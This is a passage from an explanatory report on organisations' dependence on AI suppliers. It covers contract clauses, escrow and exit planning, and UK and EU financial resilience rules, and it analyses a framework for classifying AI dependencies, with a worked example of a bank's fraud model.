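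Suppliers should give notice of changes as well as retirements. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 changed which requests it would answer, although the model's name stayed the same. A supplier can't always announce a security fix in advance, so a sensible clause allows urgent changes without notice but requires an explanation soon afterwards.

Audit rights let a buyer inspect things it can't see through the product. For Ed, useful audit rights would have covered AllHere's finances, its subcontractors and the places where it processed pupils' data. A district with a small technology team may never use a broad right to inspect everything, so it may do better with two fixed reports a year. Customers of a large model supplier usually have to rely on reports by outside auditors, since the supplier can't let every customer into its data centres.

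### Escrow and help with leaving

In software escrow, an independent agent holds a copy of a product's source code and releases it to the customer if a specified event happens, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Escrow works well for conventional software that the customer runs on its own machines. Once it has the code, the customer can fix faults itself or hire someone to do so.

Escrow is much less useful for a hosted AI model. Few suppliers would deposit the weights, which are among their most valuable property. A customer that got them would still need the hardware to run them. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, so just holding it in memory would require at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The deposit would also have to include the software that runs the model, since the Claude faults of 2025 showed that the same weights can give worse answers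 when that software is wrong. Escrow would not have released Fable 5, because Anthropic was still in business and the government had restricted access to the model.

Escrow makes more sense for a product such as Ed. AllHere could have deposited the chatbot's code, its instructions, its connections to school systems and a guide to running it. The deposit has to be up to date and complete, which somebody outside the supplier can check by building a working copy from it once a year. The district would also have needed a contractor to run the copy and its own account with the company that supplied the language model.

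US bankruptcy law lets a customer keep certain rights to software it has licensed from a bankrupt supplier, but it doesn't require the supplier to keep maintaining the software. Even if a school district keeps its rights to a chatbot, parents can't use it when the servers are off.

Exit clauses require the supplier to help the buyer leave. A good one specifies which data the supplier returns, in what format and how soon, how long the old service keeps running and at what price, and when the supplier deletes its copies. A bankrupt supplier may be unable to do any of this. The buyer should therefore receive its data during the contract, for example in a monthly export that it opens and checks.

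### Three sets of procurement guidance

Three documents from 2025 address many of these issues for different buyers. Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), applies to federal agencies. The EU model contractual clauses for AI give public buyers ready-made text, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. IEEE 3119-2025, from an international engineering association, is a standard for buying AI and automated decision systems.

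| | OMB M-25-22 | EU model clauses | IEEE 3119-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Instructions to agencies | Contract text to attach to a main agreement | A process to follow |
| Force | Binding on the federal agencies it covers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Main help against dependence | Portable data and models, knowledge transfer and clear pricing | Documentation, and rights over the data sets the system uses | Evaluation of the supplier before purchase and monitoring afterwards |
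| Checks on the system | Regular testing and monitoring during the contract | Audits, logs, and requirements for accuracy and robustness | Separate evaluations of the supplier and its product |
| What the buyer has to add | The exact contract wording | Payment, liability and other commercial terms | The contract itself |

M-25-22 addresses dependence on one supplier most directly. It also directs agencies to require notice before a supplier adds new AI features to an existing service. The EU clauses follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so they cover documentation and oversight better than what happens if the supplier runs out of money. The IEEE standard starts earlier, with whether the buyer has defined the problem it wants to solve and whether AI suits that problem.

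A school district could use the IEEE process to choose a supplier, the EU text as a basis for audit and documentation clauses, and the memorandum's list to check that it can leave that supplier. None of the three applied to Los Angeles in 2023 and 2024, because all came later and none binds a US school district.

### Which terms would have helped

| Term | Fable 5 | Ed | Cursor | Ordinary retirement |
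|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability credits | Little or nothing | Little, as AllHere had no money | No | No |
| Notice period | No, the order took effect at once | Only if AllHere had kept to it | Yes, 76 days | Yes |
| Audit of finances and data handling | No | Possibly, before the collapse | No | No |
| Payment in stages | No | Yes | No | No |
| Code escrow | No | Possibly, with a contractor ready | No | Unlikely |
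| Regular data export | Useful when switching | Yes | Useful when switching | Useful when switching |
| Right to use another model in the same product | Yes | No, the product itself had stopped | Yes | Yes |

The change-of-control clause worked against Cursor because it gave OpenAI the right to leave. Cursor could have asked for a longer notice period after a sale, or for a promise to keep supplying the models it already had. OpenAI might have refused, since its stated worry was how a new owner would use its technology. Cursor's customers had no part in that contract. At most, they could have asked for a refund if a named model disappeared and the freedom to use their own keys.

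For Fable 5, the most useful contract would have been one with another supplier, or permission to send the same work to Opus 4.8. No clause could have obliged Anthropic to break a government order, so TechRadar's article is right that a contract alone can't guarantee access.

Los Angeles had more options because AllHere's troubles built up before the chatbot went offline. Staged payments would have limited the loss, and a monthly export would have given the district its own copy of the data. Many small buyers can't negotiate escrow or audit rights, but they can usually refuse to pay a year in advance, and can download their data while the supplier still has staff to answer questions about it.

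## Banks under UK and EU resilience rules: assessing the service that depends on AI

Banks and insurers in the UK and the EU have less choice than a school district about how thoroughly to prepare for losing a supplier, because their regulators require them to plan for the loss of technology they depend on, including AI. Under the UK rules, firms start with a service that customers use, such as paying a bill, and then identify the systems it depends on.

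### Important services and impact tolerances

Two UK regulators apply closely matched resilience rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates conduct across the financial industry. The rules took effect in March 2022, and firms had until March 2025 to meet them in full.

A bank starts by identifying its important business services. A service is important if the bank provides it to outside clients and its disruption could cause them intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. Card payments would normally qualify, but the bank's own payroll and a chatbot that answers staff questions about holidays would not.

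The firm then maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each important service needs. The map should include any AI model the service uses, even one built into another product. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to include suppliers that depend on AI.

For each important service, the firm sets an impact tolerance. The FCA's Handbook defines this as the maximum tolerable level of disruption, measured by a length of time "in addition to any other relevant metrics". A bank might decide that card payments can be down for at most four hours and that at most 50,000 customers can be affected. An impact tolerance marks the point at which harm to customers becomes intolerable, regardless of which system failed, whereas a recovery target for a database describes how fast engineers hope to repair it.

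Finally, the firm tests whether it can stay within its tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The FCA's guidance suggests scenarios such as corrupted data, missing key staff and the loss of a supplier's services. The board approves a written self-assessment, and the firm has to fix the weaknesses it finds.

The scenarios that count as plausible change over time. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that advanced AI will probably make cyber attacks faster and more complex, so firms have to prepare for harsher scenarios. He added that the Bank might expect critical services to have a stand-in facility that provides a minimum level of service, or to be able to rebuild their systems from nothing in an isolated environment. By October, the Bank was discussing such recovery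 options with banks, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026).

Responding to an attack can breach a tolerance. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) gives revoking credentials and taking systems offline as examples. A bank that intends to revoke stolen credentials immediately should know beforehand how long its payments can run without them.

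### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers similar topics to the UK rules but is more prescriptive about technology and suppliers.

All but the very smallest financial firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The most significant firms must also hire testers to attack their live systems, normally every three years. A firm must send its regulator a first notice of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, and then send fuller reports.

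These deadlines suit outages better than silent degradation. DORA's definition of an incident includes harm to the integrity of data, so a model that fills a bank's records with wrong decisions could qualify. But if nobody notices the problem for four weeks, the bank can wait until then to send its first notice and still meet every deadline.

DORA also requires firms to keep a register of all their contracts with technology suppliers. For each supplier that supports a critical function, firms must record on the standard form how hard it would be to replace, whether they have an exit plan and whether they have identified alternatives. They must also document their exit plans and test them sufficiently. EU banks therefore have a legal duty to carry out something like the substitution test described earlier for their critical suppliers, though DORA doesn't prescribe that particular test.

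### Which suppliers regulators oversee directly

A single bank has little power over a global cloud company, and many banks use the same companies. In October 2025, a cloud outage affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Both the UK and the EU therefore let financial regulators oversee certain suppliers directly.

In the UK, the Treasury chooses these "critical third parties". Its first four were the Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle companies that serve the UK, and regulators began overseeing them on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* explains that they must follow six fundamental rules, and Tech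 Monitor lists resilience tests and regular self-assessments among their duties.

The EU designated 19 companies as critical technology providers under DORA in November 2025. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. UK and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing such suppliers, as reported in Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026).

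Neither of these lists includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as cloud computing, but the UK rules apply to the "systemic services" that a designated company provides to the financial sector, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). A bank therefore shouldn't assume that regulators oversee every AI product those companies sell. Linklaters expects the Treasury to add more companies over time.

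Designation also leaves the bank responsible for its own services. Even if regulators had been overseeing Anthropic in June 2026, Fable 5 would still have become unavailable when the US order arrived.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose to people. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", both inside the system and around it, and developers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. The article also covers poisoned training data, inputs designed to fool a model, and feedback loops in systems that keep learning from their own outputs.

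Parliament and the Council postponed these duties in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. The deadline for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

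| | UK resilience rules | DORA | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | An important service | Technology and the functions it supports | A high-risk AI system's performance |
| Who has the duty | The financial firm | The financial firm | The system's provider, usually its developer |
| In force | Fully since March 2025 | Since January 2025 | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| A bought fraud detector | Covered if an important service needs it | Covered | Normally exempt |

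The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. A bank's whole payment service could therefore depend on a fraud detector that doesn't have to meet Article 15.

### Shelby's argument

In *The AI Resilience Gap* (July 2026), Oxford computer scientist Jonathan Shelby argues that firms manage their AI under one set of rules and neglect the other.

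The AI Act and NIST's framework mostly concern whether a system is accurate, fair, safe and well documented, while resilience rules concern whether the service continues when a system fails. An accurate, fair and well-documented system can therefore still be one that the service can't run without.

A credit model could, for example, treat every group of applicants fairly and come with excellent documentation. But if only one company sells it and nobody at the bank can assess a loan without it, lending stops when that company stops supplying it. Shelby distinguishes the two kinds of rule a little too sharply, since NIST counts resilience as part of trustworthiness and Article 15 mentions backups. His point still stands, because neither limits how long customers can go without a loan decision.

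His next premise is that resilience rules already apply to AI. Under DORA, an AI system that supports a financial service is information technology like any other. Under the UK rules, it is a resource that banks must include when they map what the service depends on. The FCA takes the same view.

Shelby then argues that a time limit misses silent degradation. In his example, a bank starts lending to a new type of customer and its credit model's scores get worse, but the bank doesn't breach a tolerance based on downtime. He also mentions models that give different answers to the same input, hostile instructions hidden in inputs, and agents whose errors spread before anyone can step in.

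The UK rules already let banks account for these failures, because the FCA's definition of impact tolerance permits measures besides time. A bank could add a limit on wrong answers without waiting for a new rule.

Shelby's remaining premises are reasons why banks haven't closed the gap themselves. He writes that the specialists who check a bank's models and the staff who plan for disruption rarely share a list of AI systems, though he gives no figures for this. Many banks also depend on the same few AI companies, and no bank can see how many others would fail with it. (Switching to another company's model may not help with wrong answers, since different models often make the same mistakes.) He concludes that banks should manage their AI dependencies as part of resilience planning, under the senior manager responsible for it.

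### The five steps and the matrix

Shelby turns this into a method with five steps:

1. List every AI component that each important service uses, including those inside bought products.
2. Classify each one by how critical it is and how easily the firm could manage without it.
3. Extend impact tolerances to cover wrong answers as well as downtime.
4. Give each important dependency a fallback, and test it.
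5. Add up the dependencies on each AI company, since several minor uses of one model may together be critical.

The second step uses a matrix. A component is *substitutable* if the firm can adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and time. It is *degradable* if the service can fall back to a reduced or manual process within its impact tolerance, and *irreducible* if neither is possible.

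| | Substitutable | Degradable | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High criticality** | Tier 2: rehearse the fallback | Tier 2: rehearse the fallback | Tier 1: inform the board, plan an exit and try to make it replaceable |
| **Low criticality** | Tier 4: ordinary monitoring | No treatment listed | Tier 3: watch that it doesn't become critical |

Shelby's list of treatments leaves out components of low criticality that are degradable, but ordinary monitoring would presumably do for them too.

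A component can change tier even if no one modifies it. Shelby describes a bank whose chatbot answers routine customer questions, with a call centre able to take over. The chatbot is degradable as long as the call centre has enough staff. If the bank cuts the call centre because the chatbot works well, the chatbot moves towards Tier 1.

### A fraud model with and without a rules engine

Shelby also gives the example of a transaction-monitoring model that has replaced a rules engine, a program that applies fixed rules such as "hold any first payment over £5,000 to a new account". He gives no numbers, so those here are invented.

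Suppose a bank sends two million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A model bought from a vendor holds 4,000 suspicious payments a day for analysts to check, including 800 of the fraudulent ones. The bank's 60 analysts on duty each day can check 84 payments each, or 5,040 in total.

If the bank has scrapped its rules engine and the model stops, the bank can either let every payment through unchecked or stop them all. The model is highly critical and irreducible, so it belongs in Tier 1.

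If the bank has kept the rules engine, its records will probably describe the model as degradable, which would put it in Tier 2. But if the rules hold 12,000 payments a day, the bank would need 143 analysts to check them, more than it has, so the fallback would not work. The bank could narrow the rules to hold 5,000 payments a day, which its existing staff can check, but it would then catch 350 frauds a day instead of 500.

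Now suppose the bank decides that harm becomes intolerable when 1,000 more frauds than usual have got through in one incident:

| Situation | Frauds missed per day | More than usual | Time until the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model working | 200 | 0 | – |
| Model running but catching only 60% | 400 | 200 | 5 days |
| Original rules, with 143 analysts | 500 | 300 | 80 hours |
| Tightened rules, with 60 analysts | 650 | 450 | 53 hours |
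| No checks | 1,000 | 800 | 30 hours |

The model that catches only 60% of frauds breaches the limit in five days with perfect uptime.

Shelby recommends thresholds that trigger the fallback when correctness drops too low, but the fallback may be worse than the faulty model. If this bank switched to the tightened rules as soon as the model's catch rate fell to 60%, it would miss 650 frauds a day instead of 400. It should raise an alarm at 60% but switch only if the model catches less than 35%, the share that the rules catch. Between those levels, the bank can keep the model running while the supplier repairs it and use the analysts' 1,040 spare checks a day on payments that only the rules flag.

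The bank also has to notice the problem. It can run the model every day on a canary set of past frauds. By the sample-size formula used earlier, about 80 frauds are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 60%. But this check won't reveal a new kind of fraud that the model has never caught, and the bank depends on customers' reports to find out which of those payments were fraudulent. If a quarter of victims report the fraud on the same day, reports would rise from about 50 a day to about 100, far more than chance would explain. Shelby's practical test is whether a firm can detect a failing service before its customers do, and the bank's reliance on their reports makes that close to impossible for new kinds of fraud.

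The model can also fail in the opposite direction. If it starts holding 20,000 payments a day, most of them honest, the analysts fall behind at once. By the second day, more than 5,000 customers have been waiting over 24 hours for their payments to go out. The bank's tolerances might therefore look like this:

| Failure | Tolerance | What the bank monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stop | 4 hours | Payments sent per minute |
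| Payments go out unchecked | 24 hours | Whether the model or the rules are running |
| Only the tightened rules are running | 48 hours | Time since the switch |
| The model misses more fraud | 1,000 extra frauds in one incident | Daily canary score and customers' reports |
| The model holds honest payments | 5,000 held for over 24 hours | The analysts' queue |

The limits for unchecked payments and for the tightened rules leave a few hours' margin before the number of extra frauds reaches 1,000. They don't override the law, so a bank that must monitor payments for money laundering can't stop monitoring for a day just because its own tolerance allows it.

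Keeping the rules engine costs money because somebody has to update the rules as fraudsters adapt. Suppose two specialists do this for a combined £160,000 a year, and on each day without the model the tightened rules stop 350 frauds of £400 each, saving £140,000. The engine then pays for itself if the model is down for more than about 27 hours a year, and a model with 99.5% availability would be down for about 44 hours.

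But the engine keeps the bank within its limit for only about two days. If the supplier were unavailable for 19 days, as Fable 5 was, the bank would breach the limit on the third day. Hiring enough analysts for the original rules would add only another 27 hours. This model is degradable in a weekend outage but irreducible in a bankruptcy, unless the bank has a second model it can switch on within two days.

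### Checking that the fallback is real

Shelby's strongest advice is that a fallback a firm has documented but not resourced "is not a control". He is especially sceptical of human oversight, which many firms name as their answer to AI failure. Human oversight works only if the firm still has the people, they can still do the job without AI, and they practise doing so often enough. The colonoscopy studies show that firms can't assume people will keep that skill.

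The bank can find out in stages. It can first run the rules engine silently, as a hospital does with a new sepsis alarm, and count how many payments it would hold. This takes little effort and would have exposed the 12,000 problem on the first day. Next, the bank can check when somebody last changed the rules and whether the engine still receives all the data it needs. Then it can switch the model off for an hour, and later for a full working day.

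If the fallback fails, the bank should reclassify the model as irreducible until it has repaired the fallback. This is uncomfortable because the bank must tell its board that a critical service has a Tier 1 dependency. But if the bank keeps the old label, its register will be inaccurate, because the model has no working backup.

### Weaknesses of the framework

Shelby's single-author preprint applies the framework to three invented examples and reports no results from a real firm, so nobody knows whether banks that use it recover faster or breach fewer tolerances. It is also unclear whether two assessors would put the same system in the same tier.

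Shelby acknowledges that the categories are qualitative and suggests a numerical score for substitutability as future work. The most useful measure would be switching time. His definition of "substitutable" requires an acceptable switching time but doesn't tie it to the impact tolerance. A critical model that takes six weeks to replace could therefore count as substitutable and be placed in Tier 2, even if the service can survive only two days without it. The simplest fix is to call a model substitutable only if its measured switching time is shorter than the impact tolerance.

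Shelby concedes that a firm can monitor a model it runs itself far more easily than one it uses over the internet, which may change without notice. A canary set helps detect large declines in quality, but a buyer can miss smaller problems, such as the routing error that affected 0.8% of Claude requests in August 2025. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs has published a model for dividing responsibility for security between AI companies and financial firms, according to Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Shelby hopes similar work will also settle who must monitor for declining quality.

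Much of the framework deliberately repeats what the rules already require, because Shelby wants firms to avoid keeping a separate register for AI. Its main additions are the tolerance for wrong answers and the requirement to test fallbacks. A bank can adopt both without using the tiers.

### What firms report about their AI suppliers

The Bank of England and the FCA survey financial firms about AI every two years. In the 2026 survey, 86% of 196 firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems reported and 53% of the high-materiality ones, which matter most to the business. In 2024, they provided a third of all AI uses, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

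The three largest cloud companies accounted for 79% of the cloud supplier relationships that firms reported. The three largest companies providing AI models over the internet accounted for 54% of the relationships reported with such providers. Firms rated many of their cloud suppliers as highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested their exit plans. In Shelby's terms, many of these suppliers would belong in or near Tier 1.

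Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) urges care with comparisons over time, because the mix of firms and the questions changed. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. The ten respondents with the most AI had 62% of the high-materiality systems, so the totals mostly describe a few large institutions. Firms reported all of this themselves, which probably makes the result on exit plans more believable, since few would understate their preparations to a regulator.

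There is less evidence on mapping. In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice it had seen in firms. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and some had no formal process for testing and approving new uses, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). These firms probably don't have a complete map either. The examples don't show how common these problems are.

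### Are the existing rules enough?

UK regulators think existing rules are enough for AI, at least for now. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, defends rules that apply to any technology because AI is changing quickly and flexible rules can keep up. She adds that firms have welcomed this approach, but that is weaker support because companies seldom ask for more regulation. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee in October that the regulator wasn't asking for new powers over AI. However, the FCA plans to extend its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500.

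The Treasury Committee had been much more critical in January, in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). It accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach, which Breeden denies in her letter. It called for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. It also questioned why the Treasury had not designated anyone in more than a year.

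The Treasury designated the four cloud companies in July, but by the end of November it had not designated any company that mainly develops AI models, so the committee had got only part of what it wanted. Breeden had said that an AI provider could qualify if its failure threatened financial stability. She also reported that firms weren't yet using advanced AI in ways that posed such a threat, although the risk could grow quickly.

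The regulators are right that a bank doesn't need a new rule to set a tolerance for wrong answers or test a fallback. But firms have to work out how flexible rules apply to AI, and the survey suggests that most haven't tested what happens if they have to leave a supplier. Published examples of good tolerances would help, even if they weren't binding.

The committee's case is strongest on problems that no single firm can solve. A bank can assess its own reliance on an AI company, but only the authorities can find out how many other banks rely on the same company. Bailey wrote in July that future tests will probably have to give more weight to several firms failing at once and to faults that spread through shared suppliers.

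The Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how institutions respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause, so it mainly treats AI as a means of attack. Regulators could add a scenario in which every bank loses access to a popular model at the same time, which no bank could call implausible after June 2026.
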